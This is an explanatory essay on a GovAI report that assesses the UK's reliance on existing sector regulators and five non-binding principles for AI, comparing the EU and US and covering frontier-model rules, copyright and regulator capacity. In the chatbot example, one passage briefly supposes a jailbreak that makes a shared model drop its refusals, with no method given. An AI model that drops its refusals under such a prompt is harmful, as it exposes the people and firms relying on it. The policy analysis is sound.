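# Oliver Ritchie's assessment of the UK's reliance on existing regulators and shared principles for AI

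## The report and the policy it assesses

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence. It relies on existing regulators, the public bodies that oversee a sector or a body of law, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for finance, Ofcom for online safety and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data. Since 2023 the government has asked them to apply the same five principles to AI, each in its own field. The policy has outlasted two prime ministers. When a parliamentary committee called for an AI law in September 2026, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply. It has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

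*From Turing to Tomorrow* traces how the UK came to rely on existing regulators and shared principles for AI, and proposes what it should do next. Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman wrote the report at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and released it in July 2025 as a preprint of a book chapter. Ritchie and Anderljung share first authorship, and the report's views are those of all three. Anderljung was previously lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on regulating the most capable models.

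Ritchie worked at HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, where he led the team that advised the Chancellor on the economics and science of Covid-19, and then on UK policy at GovAI. He is now UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's profile *Oliver Ritchie*. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Ritchie sets out his own views in a 2026 essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which is a pitch to a future government under Andy Burnham. He also says in the essay that he cares deeply about the Labour party.

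### Five principles and no duty to apply them

The policy's main text is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy to Parliament) from March of that year. It contains the five cross-sector principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and withstand attack, and the people responsible should keep checking its risks for as long as it is in use.
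- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
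- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a serious risk of harm.

The principles are deliberately broad because ministers wanted each regulator to work out what fairness or safety means in its own sector and to publish guidance, jointly with other regulators where their fields overlap. The last principle is weaker than it sounds. The government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so someone with a complaint about an AI decision has only the remedies already available under existing law.

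Regulators have no legal duty to apply the principles. In 2023 the government declined to write them into statute, saying that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. It expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, but kept the option of dropping the idea if the voluntary version worked. It has not introduced that duty. A bank that discriminates in its lending breaks equality law, as it would have done before 2023, but ignoring the fairness principle is not a separate offence. The principles guide regulators' work without giving them new powers.

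The other half of the policy is, in the words of a UK government heading, "Regulating the use – not the technology". The government refused to label whole sectors or technologies as high-risk. For example, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery may be fairly harmless even in a power plant, which is critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes retailer does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used as part of a medical diagnosis.

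The UK's approach is point-of-use regulation, which means rules on what people and firms do with an AI system in a particular setting. The alternative, or supplement, is model-level regulation, which means rules on how a company builds, tests, secures and releases the underlying model, however people later use it. Ritchie compares the first to rules on how to drive and the second to rules that every car must have seatbelts. The UK has plenty of rules on the use of AI but hardly any on the models themselves.

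### One chatbot in a bank, a hospital and a shop

Suppose an American company trains a large language model and sells access to it, and three British organisations build chatbots on it. The law that applies varies between the chatbots, even though they all use the same model.

| Setting | What the chatbot does | Main regulators | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Helps staff decide on loans | FCA; ICO for personal data | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the FCA's rulebook; Equality Act 2010; data protection law |
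| Hospital | Asks patients about symptoms and suggests likely causes | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA); ICO | Medical device regulations; Equality Act 2010; data protection law |
| Online clothes shop | Answers questions about sizes and refunds | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); ICO | Consumer protection law; data protection law |

In 2023 the government gave the example of a credit tool that learns from biased data, leading a lender to offer people different terms according to their race or gender. The Equality Act covers such discriminatory outcomes, the Financial Conduct Authority has fairness requirements for financial firms, and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

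In the hospital, a wrong answer can injure someone. Medical device law applies to products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, so the symptom checker would probably have to meet the MHRA's safety requirements, while a chatbot that only books appointments would not. Even so, the government acknowledged in the white paper's own example of an automated triage system that liability for incorrect medical advice might be unclear.

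Ritchie and colleagues point out that the ban on misleading commercial practices applies whether or not AI generated them. For example, it would cover a shop's chatbot promising a refund that the shop does not intend to pay. They cite the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations, which was slightly out of date. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 had replaced those regulations in April 2025, though it kept the ban.

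So far the system copes reasonably well. But suppose somebody discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to drop its refusals. All three chatbots may have the flaw at once. The FCA can press the bank, the MHRA can press the maker of the symptom checker and the CMA can press the shop, but none of those firms trained the model and they have limited means to fix it. No existing regulator has the general job of asking the American company the questions that matter: what tests it ran before release, whether the model can help a stranger hack a bank or make a biological weapon, whether a thief could copy it, whether the company should have released it at all, and whom it must tell when something goes wrong.

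MPs came to much the same view in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory power for the state to access a model, no duty on developers to report incidents and no power for anyone to halt a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned with who is liable. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) contains the complaint that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often in a worse position to spot or prevent harm.

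The glossary to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper, counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a bank that retrains the chatbot on its own records would be both a developer and a deployer. The questions above still apply, because the bank has no way of knowing how the original company tested or guarded the model it started from.

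On paper, the cross-sector principles apply to the original developer, because the safety principle covers a system's whole life, including design and training. But the principles work through regulators, so applying them to developers requires a regulator with the right remit. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none is dedicated to it.

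The gap is only partial. If the company used personal data to train its model, data protection law can apply to the training as well as to the finished chatbot, and the ICO can look into it. The government also tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that might go much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a hostile opinion piece, reads the clause as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models when, for example, an energy company relies on the model. That would be model-level regulation, though it would come through cyber security law and leave many other questions unaddressed. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the government was still promising to pass it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

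One public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), does ask developers about their models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, does research and advises ministers. AISI is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and Ritchie stresses that it cannot compel them to engage with it or to act on a danger it has found. Burnham's announcement on 30 November did not change this. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

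### Two meanings of "principles"

Discussions of UK policy use "principles" for two different things, and the report contains both. One is the set of five cross-sector principles listed above, which the government addressed to regulators. They concern AI in every part of the economy and have no legal force of their own.

Ritchie and colleagues also want legally binding, principles-based requirements for the handful of companies that develop frontier AI. These would state the result a company must achieve and leave the method to the company. The authors sketch three requirements. A developer would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, take measures against the theft of its models, and give relevant information to regulators, to businesses that build on its models and to users.

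To prevent theft, a detailed rule might specify which security controls a developer has to install, but it would become outdated as attackers improved. Under a principles-based requirement, the developer chooses its own defences, and a regulator can take enforcement action if they are not good enough. The authors propose a new regulator for this purpose. A company that fell short would be breaking the law, whereas neglecting a cross-sector principle is not in itself illegal.

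The report calls for principles-based regulation in the form of binding duties on companies that the government's five principles barely affect. Readers may mistake this for more of what the UK already has, partly because ministers described their own non-binding framework in 2023 as "principles-based regulation".

### How to read the report

Readers have to piece together the report's assessment of the existing regulators from both its history and its policy discussion, because it has no scorecard, list of criteria or grading of the FCA against Ofcom. About half of the text is history, from Charles Babbage's calculating machines to the Labour government of early 2025. The rest covers that government's aims and then eight policy topics, including barriers to adoption, frontier AI, copyright, discrimination and unemployment. For each topic, the report describes the problem and then the options.

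The policy topics are the better guide to the authors' own views. When they would leave a matter to existing law, or amend it, they in effect approve of the UK approach. For example, they would update the current legal framework on discrimination rather than write a separate code for AI, and they think the government was right to tackle sexually explicit deepfakes by adding criminal offences for existing legal structures to enforce. When they want a new institution, most clearly for frontier AI, they have found something the UK approach cannot do.

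Much of the criticism in the report's history of the policy comes from other people. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, made the sharpest one, that the policy would amount to "toothless exhortation". The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, raised the specific worries about regulators' expertise, coordination and resources in 2022. Ritchie and colleagues report these criticisms without disputing them, which suggests some sympathy. But their own comment on the Institute's worries is milder, calling the government's ability to carry out its approach "uncertain" at the time. They also leave existing regulators with much of the work, which would be odd if they thought those regulators were toothless in general.

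Overall, they think the UK has found a workable position between a more cautious EU and a US less willing to address risks. They would keep existing regulators at the centre of governing most uses of AI, with updated law on matters such as discrimination and AI agents. But they think the development of frontier AI already warrants binding rules and its own regulator, and they warn that waiting until the technology's course is clear risks letting significant harm happen first.

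## 2016 to 2022: why the UK chose existing regulators, and whether they can do the job

The UK's reliance on existing regulators began as a decision to wait. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to October 2016, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on robotics and AI. The MPs worried about biased systems and wanted close scrutiny of AI tools, but thought further study should come before regulation. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, took a compatible view in April 2017, saying that overarching rules would be inappropriate but that particular uses of AI might merit restriction.

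In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that AI-specific regulation was inappropriate at that stage, and that sector regulators were able to consider how AI affected their own sectors. Ministers were still citing that view three years later, according to Clifford Chance's *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021). The committee wanted companies to tell users when AI was making "significant or sensitive decisions", but only under a voluntary code.

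The committee was concerned about bias, data protection and the dominance of a few technology companies. It had also discussed superintelligent machines, but decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Relying on existing regulators was sensible for those risks. A bank that uses a biased lending model, for example, already has a regulator. The peers were not deciding how to oversee companies that train general-purpose models, and they had no particular reason to in early 2018.

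Brexit explains less of the UK's reliance on existing regulators than ministers' speeches suggest. The 2016 referendum made it possible to diverge from EU rules, but Theresa May, prime minister until 2019, wanted to stay fairly close to them. Her government also had no AI-specific regulation, and called its approach "agile". Boris Johnson's government renamed it "pro-innovation". In a July 2021 policy paper, his technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, presented it as a new opportunity created by leaving the EU, although the basic policy was already three years old. In the same paper, the government conceded that many digital businesses were operating "without appropriate guardrails" because existing rules were not designed for their technology.

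Later in 2021, the UK Government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Ministers kept the 2018 position for the time being but promised to review whether to scrap some existing rules or write new ones that applied across sectors. A white paper due the following year was to consider the case for cross-sector rules. It was published in March 2023, after Johnson had resigned and Liz Truss had served 49 days as prime minister.

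The government filled in the details in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a policy paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ministers asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks", to coordinate with each other, and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on AI developers and users. They used two characteristics, adaptiveness and autonomy from humans, to mark out what the policy covered instead of fixing a definition of AI, according to *Deviation for innovation*, a summary by the law firm Burness Paull.

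### The case for existing regulators

The best argument for the approach is that risk depends on how people use a system, which is also the argument for point-of-use regulation. A witness who made this argument in evidence to the UK Parliament added that existing regulators might be the best people to design any new rules. A medicines regulator already knows what dangerous medical advice looks like, which a new AI regulator would have to learn.

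Existing law also applies to many uses of AI, as the bank, hospital and shop chatbots show, though some rights are hard to apply to it. A person can ask a company to delete their data, but the company cannot delete it from a trained model, so the ICO has to judge which filters or safeguards would be good enough. Even so, William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the principles of data protection law had stood the test of time.

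Relying on existing regulators also spares firms with low-risk uses of AI the burden of dealing with a new regulator, which would inevitably overlap with the old ones. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, opposed a new regulator because of this overlap, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. Most contributors to the committee's review thought a single AI regulator impractical. But the committee considered existing regulators unlikely to meet the challenge without guidance from a central body, given how complex AI is and how little expertise they had.

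Andrew Breeze, who directs online safety technology policy at Ofcom, summarised the underlying disagreement at the February 2026 hearing. He said that if AI is like electricity, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the sectors where its effects are most acute, but if it is more like pharmaceuticals, it may need its own regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, had just argued for the pharmaceuticals analogy, saying that nobody would consider doing without a medicines regulator. Ritchie and colleagues in effect use both analogies, treating most AI like electricity and the few companies at the frontier like pharmaceuticals.

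### Coordination

In the 2021 strategy, ministers accepted that regulators in different sectors might take inconsistent or even contradictory approaches, and that overlapping mandates could create unnecessary burdens. CMS's *National AI Strategy*, another law firm's summary, adds that the government also worried that companies might not know which regulator was responsible, and that AI regulation could be framed too narrowly around an existing framework such as data protection. These problems weaken the argument about burdens, because a company whose product falls under three regulators may well find one new rulebook cheaper to follow than three sets of guidance that disagree.

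Regulators had already started working on the problem. Ritchie and colleagues write that Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the FCA established the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, though the FCA only became a full member in April 2021. The four use it to share good practice and avoid duplicating work. They have set up joint teams on subjects such as algorithmic processing and end-to-end encryption, Computer Weekly reports, and they ran a one-off project on fairness in AI. The DRCF's researchers also surveyed UK firms and interviewed stakeholders for *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), which carries a disclaimer that its findings do not represent the views or policies of any member.

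As that disclaimer suggests, the DRCF is a forum that cannot bind its members or decide which of them is right. Peers on a House of Lords committee called it "a small step" and worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between regulators, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. They wanted an independent chair who could resolve those conflicts. Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, asked for legal gateways for sharing information and for compulsory audits, so that large technology companies could not play one regulator off against another.

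The DRCF is also limited by its membership, which includes only four of the 13 or more regulators with responsibilities for AI. Neither the MHRA nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the law against discrimination, is a member.

The government's own answer, announced in the 2023 white paper, was a set of "central functions" inside Whitehall. Officials would monitor how the framework was working, assess AI risks across the economy and look for gaps, but would not act as an AI regulator. In October 2024 the new Labour government added a Regulatory Innovation Office, mainly to get products approved faster but also to improve coordination between regulators.

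Online safety was the main test of whether to create a new regulator. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government proposed one for online harms in April 2019 but then gave the powers to Ofcom. This had advantages because Ofcom was already operating and had lawyers, engineers and enforcement experience. It now oversees an estimated 150,000 online services, and it can impose significant fines on them and ask a court to restrict access to a service in the UK.

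But an existing regulator, however expert, can act only within its statute. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to check first whether a service is a user-to-user platform, a search service or a pornography provider, and then whether the content is illegal or harmful to children. Breeze told the committee that some AI chatbots and image generators do not clearly fit those categories. Ofcom could investigate X, the social media company, over its chatbot Grok. But Parliament decided against covering legal misinformation, so Ofcom has no power over it unless it is a kind of content that the Act treats as harmful to children.

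### Capacity

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) is still the main study of whether regulators are ready to regulate AI. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, commissioned it. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes, and a working group convened by the ICO commented throughout. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers also began building a survey tool to track every regulator's readiness, but found that no single list of UK regulators existed and had to compile their own. Their list included both the Bank of England and the Farriers Registration Council.

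They found significant gaps in the system as a whole, within organisations and among individual staff. Many regulators were at an early stage with AI. Common obstacles were limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination, a shortage of resources and weak leadership. Regulators blamed weak leadership for much of their unreadiness. They also had trouble attracting and keeping people with the right skills.

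The Turing Institute proposed a modest remedy, a voluntary hub through which regulators could pool expertise, train staff, map risks and build common tools. An independent and authoritative body in AI would run it. The Institute itself fits that description rather well, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, although the regulators themselves favoured a neutral research organisation. They all thought a single AI regulator was the wrong solution. Their view carries some weight because they know the work, but few organisations will recommend giving part of their remit to another body.

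Regulators can sound more confident in front of MPs. In 2024 the main regulators told a parliamentary committee that they were well placed to respond to AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee still welcomed a government plan to check whether the regulators needed new powers.

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills and tools. Divided equally among 13 regulators, that is less than £800,000 each. The government had already given ten times as much, £100 million, to the taskforce that became AISI, which has no power to regulate.

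Ritchie and colleagues mention the 2024 funding without giving the sum, and they cover the Turing study in a single sentence. This is the thinnest part of their assessment. They barely examine whether existing regulators have the staff, money and powers to do the work, although their own proposals depend on it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) is an example of a fuller assessment. The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, set three tests for the government's plans: coverage (whether the principles reach the whole economy), capability (whether regulators have the powers and resources to apply them), and urgency (whether all this will happen before bad practices become entrenched).

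The most damaging weakness was gaps in coverage. Finance and pharmaceuticals have strong regulators, but no regulator has clear overall oversight of recruitment, and oversight of education and policing is uneven. Central government departments often have no direct regulator for work such as paying benefits or detecting tax fraud. In these areas, people have to rely on general laws such as data protection and equality law.

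The institute also commissioned the law firm AWO to analyse three imaginary cases. These are the most useful evidence in the report because they show what the differences mean for an individual. In the first, a lender analyses biometric data as part of a mortgage application. AWO gave the FCA a medium chance of preventing the harm, and the applicant could complain to a free ombudsman. In the second, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. AWO thought prevention unlikely because it would depend on the ICO and the EHRC, which lack information, powers and resources. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot to advise benefits applicants. AWO rated prevention very unlikely, and only the ICO could step in.

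AWO's analysis is slightly out of date. AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill, but the bill fell before the 2024 election, and a later Act has given the ICO more powers. The gaps between sectors, however, do not depend on that bill.

Figures from the February 2026 hearing show that regulators' capacity is still uneven. Ofcom has around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs at another hearing that she was not claiming "a major resourcing problem", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The EHRC's budget, by contrast, has been £17.1 million since 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions, and its duties have since grown. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described the frozen budget as a 35% cut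 over ten years, with only a small rise due in the next financial year.

The EHRC is very important to the approach because the government relies on equality law to deal with biased AI. Stephenson gave the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software did not recognise him. He had no obvious way to complain except going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity needs before the 2025 spending review, but nobody discussed this with the EHRC.

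### The Joint Committee's case for a new regulator

The same committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, gave its own verdict in September 2026, based on fairly broad evidence. Over more than a year it had received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, with witnesses including academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the minister for AI. It called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. By then the government had known about the coordination problem for five years and had tried central functions and a Regulatory Innovation Office, and the regulators had their forum.

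The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wants the regulator to set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would need prior approval and have to carry out due diligence, and the regulator could take systems off the market, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Ritchie and colleagues propose a much narrower regulator, for frontier developers.

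The committee has a strong case on powers. Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC have no power to refuse approval to a new AI product. Organisations must consult the ICO if they plan high-risk processing of personal data, but the ICO cannot veto their plans. New legislation will let it compel witnesses and demand technical reports at a company's expense, which should help it investigate, but it will still be unable to block a launch.

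The case for a single regulator is weaker, because much of what the committee heard was about money. Stephenson said that in tackling biased AI she lacked capacity more than powers, and that the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including to work together. She thought healthcare was well regulated, but gave HMRC, the tax authority, as an example of a poorly covered area. HMRC had used AI to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63% of the cases the claimants had not permanently left. More money for existing regulators would help the Uber Eats driver, but it would not by itself give anyone clear responsibility for how HMRC uses AI. Breeze was open to a coordinating body, provided it left matters to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. A funded coordinator with a duty to fill gaps would meet most of these complaints with less upheaval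 than a single regulator, although it would not provide the power to block a product.

The government has yet to give the committee a full answer. Its formal reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared when ten organisations wrote to Burnham to complain, in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the group posted on 1 December. In a letter to a different committee, the Commons business committee, on 23 September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said the government was still examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond", and ruled nothing out.

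## 2023 to mid-2025: general-purpose AI and the contrast with the EU and the US

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the UK government published its white paper. By early 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. Most of the AI that British ministers had considered until then did one job. Recommendation systems picked videos, for example, and AlphaFold, from the London company Google DeepMind, predicted protein structures. When a system has only one use, regulating that use largely regulates the system too, so the sector's regulator can deal with both. But ChatGPT could draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or write computer code. Its underlying model belonged to no sector, so no UK regulator was responsible for how OpenAI developed it.

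### Britain's answers

Officials had noticed the problem when they wrote the white paper. They promised "careful attention" to foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and which companies can adapt to many tasks. But they thought specific rules would be "premature" and might stifle innovation and slow adoption. That was a reasonable view in March 2023, when nobody knew much about how businesses would use these models.

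Lord Clement-Jones was less patient. He complained of "toothless exhortation" and correctly predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, wanted companies to have to show that their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove they had been harmed.

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that only the developers were testing frontier models, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he refused to "rush to regulate" something that nobody fully understood. He wanted the state to do its own testing, through AISI. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology minister, called him "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements.

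In February 2024 the UK government accepted that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every jurisdiction, and that highly capable general-purpose systems were a particular challenge for a framework based on context. Ministers made a case for targeted, binding requirements on the few organisations that develop such systems, while existing regulators continued to oversee how AI is used. This closely resembles what Ritchie and colleagues proposed 17 months later. But ministers set no date, and said they would legislate when they were confident that it was the right thing to do. They also noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach, which required little of them.

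In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the intention but did not commit to a bill in that session. The government later announced plans to legislate in 2025, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker run by the law firm White & Case. The law would have turned developers' voluntary agreements into legal duties and made AISI independent. But in January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "test AI long before we regulate". When the report came out in July, there was still no government bill, only a private member's bill in the Lords to create an AI Authority. That bill had already failed once under the Conservatives.

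Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. After becoming technology secretary, Kyle began to talk about showing "humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state.

### The EU and the US

The EU also began by regulating uses of AI, but through a single law, the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned a few uses, imposed duties on high-risk ones such as sorting job applications, and left most AI alone. ChatGPT was as hard to fit into this scheme as into the British one, because a general-purpose model has no particular use to classify.

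The EU responded by adding rules on the models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers of general-purpose systems should have to give information to the businesses building on them. Negotiators then added a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", initially those whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold. Their developers have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act came into force in August 2024.

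Under the EU's rules, the bank's lending tool and the hospital's symptom checker would probably be high-risk, while the shop would mainly have to make clear that customers were talking to a machine. British regulators might well set similar priorities under their older laws. The main difference is how the two systems treat the American company that trained the model, which has duties to the EU whatever its customers do with the model but no equivalent duties in the UK.

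The US approach was narrower and did not last. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. The main threshold was 10^26 operations used in training, ten times the EU's. The order gave no agency the power to block a model. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ritchie and colleagues describe his administration as reviewing the order to see what to keep. This understates the change, because the order had already been revoked and officials were reviewing the measures that agencies had taken under it.

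The US kept its export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022 and build on measures from Trump's first term. These controls affect who can build frontier AI, but not how safely American companies build it. State legislatures had mostly dealt with harms that were already visible. For example, California passed a law in 2018 that requires some bots to identify themselves, and many states acted on deepfakes.

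### Testing the authors' summary

Ritchie and colleagues describe the UK as "less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the US". They are right about the EU, but whether the comparison with the US holds depends on what counts as addressing a risk.

If summits and testing count, the authors are right, and the UK was also ahead of the EU. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK got 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU to agree a declaration on frontier risks. At the Seoul summit six months later, which the UK co-hosted, leading developers promised to write safety frameworks for their frontier models. The UK also spent far more on AISI than the EU or the US spent on their equivalents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup" when it tests his company's models.

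The UK's record on binding law is worse. For 15 months, American developers had to report to the US government on their largest models, but not to the UK government. After Trump revoked the order requiring this, they didn't have to report to either. So on frontier development the UK was first behind the US and then level with it, and was not ahead at any point before July 2025. The paper's summary is more accurate for uses of AI, because the UK has an online safety regulator and a data protection law that covers the whole economy, whereas the US has no general federal privacy law.

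The UK weakened even its record on summits in February 2025, when it joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Ritchie and colleagues mention in their history of the summits that China signed, but not that the UK refused.

### Copyright

Whether a company may copy copyrighted books, articles and pictures to train a model without the owners' permission depends on where it makes the copies.

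- In the US, perhaps. The "fair use" doctrine allows some copying without permission, and the courts are working out whether it covers training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training itself, although Anthropic still had to answer for keeping pirated books.
- In the EU, generally yes, unless the owner has opted out. This is the effect of an exemption for text and data mining, which includes commercial mining.
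- In the UK, probably not. Developers need a licence from each owner or a suitable exemption, and the exemptions are narrow.

The UK's copyright rule on training AI models is stricter on paper than the EU's or the US's, but a company can easily avoid it by training its model abroad and then selling it in Britain. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the EU, unlike the UK, restricts the sale of models whose developers did not follow its copyright law, wherever they trained them.

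Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Getty dropped its training claim because it accepted there was no evidence that the training happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, though Getty later won permission to appeal. The UK's rule therefore discourages companies from training or adapting models in Britain but does little for British artists whose work they copy elsewhere.

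Conservative and Labour governments have both tried to settle the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work. The Sunak government failed to broker a voluntary code between technology firms and the creative industries. In December 2024 Labour consulted on an opt-out for rights holders, similar to the EU's, with more transparency about training data. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wanted to go further and make every model marketed in the UK comply with UK copyright law, including during training. The Lords voted for this repeatedly in 2025, but the Commons rejected it each time and the Lords gave way. Ritchie and colleagues favour transparency and an easy system for bulk licensing, but admit that these probably won't settle the dispute.

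The dispute has since entered the debate on frontier AI. At Labour's 2026 conference Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that infringes copyright is more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution. A bigger flaw in Narayan's argument is that British companies and public services rely on models trained in other countries, and copyright law does not make those models any safer.

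### The EU since the report

The EU has postponed a large part of its law. In May 2026 it adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. These are the main dates after the change:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
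| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to use to show compliance were not ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives the EU more time and leaves the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

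The delay makes the British decision not to copy the EU's rules on uses of AI look fairly sensible. It is much weaker evidence about frontier regulation, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models, the part closest to Labour's promise, took effect on time in August 2025. But the Commission has not yet asked for technical standards for these models, and developers who follow its code of practice do not get the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would give them.

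Asress Gikay, an AI and law academic at Brunel University London, had already argued that the UK should not copy the EU, but that its own framework falls short. His main objection to the EU's approach, according to the university's *New study*, is that it relies on a closed list of high-risk systems and does not consistently consider context. A delivery robot is low-risk inside a warehouse and much riskier on a city street, but he thinks the EU's AI Act would treat it the same in both places. He also thinks the list misses dangerous uses, such as border management and anti-money-laundering checks. The border example is weak, because the final Act lists several uses in migration and border control as high-risk.

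Gikay also criticises the UK's five cross-sector principles. He thinks the UK takes flexibility "to the extreme" by giving regulators no statutory duty to apply them. He wants Parliament to define high risk through a broad principle that regulators and judges would apply case by case, and to set up a central authority with statutory powers to coordinate enforcement across sectors. These changes would strengthen point-of-use regulation and might help with the gaps between regulators. But his objections to the EU are about how it classifies uses, so they are a weak argument against binding duties on the few companies that develop frontier models.

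### The US since the report, and where that leaves Britain

In the US, the states have legislated first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Trump has issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

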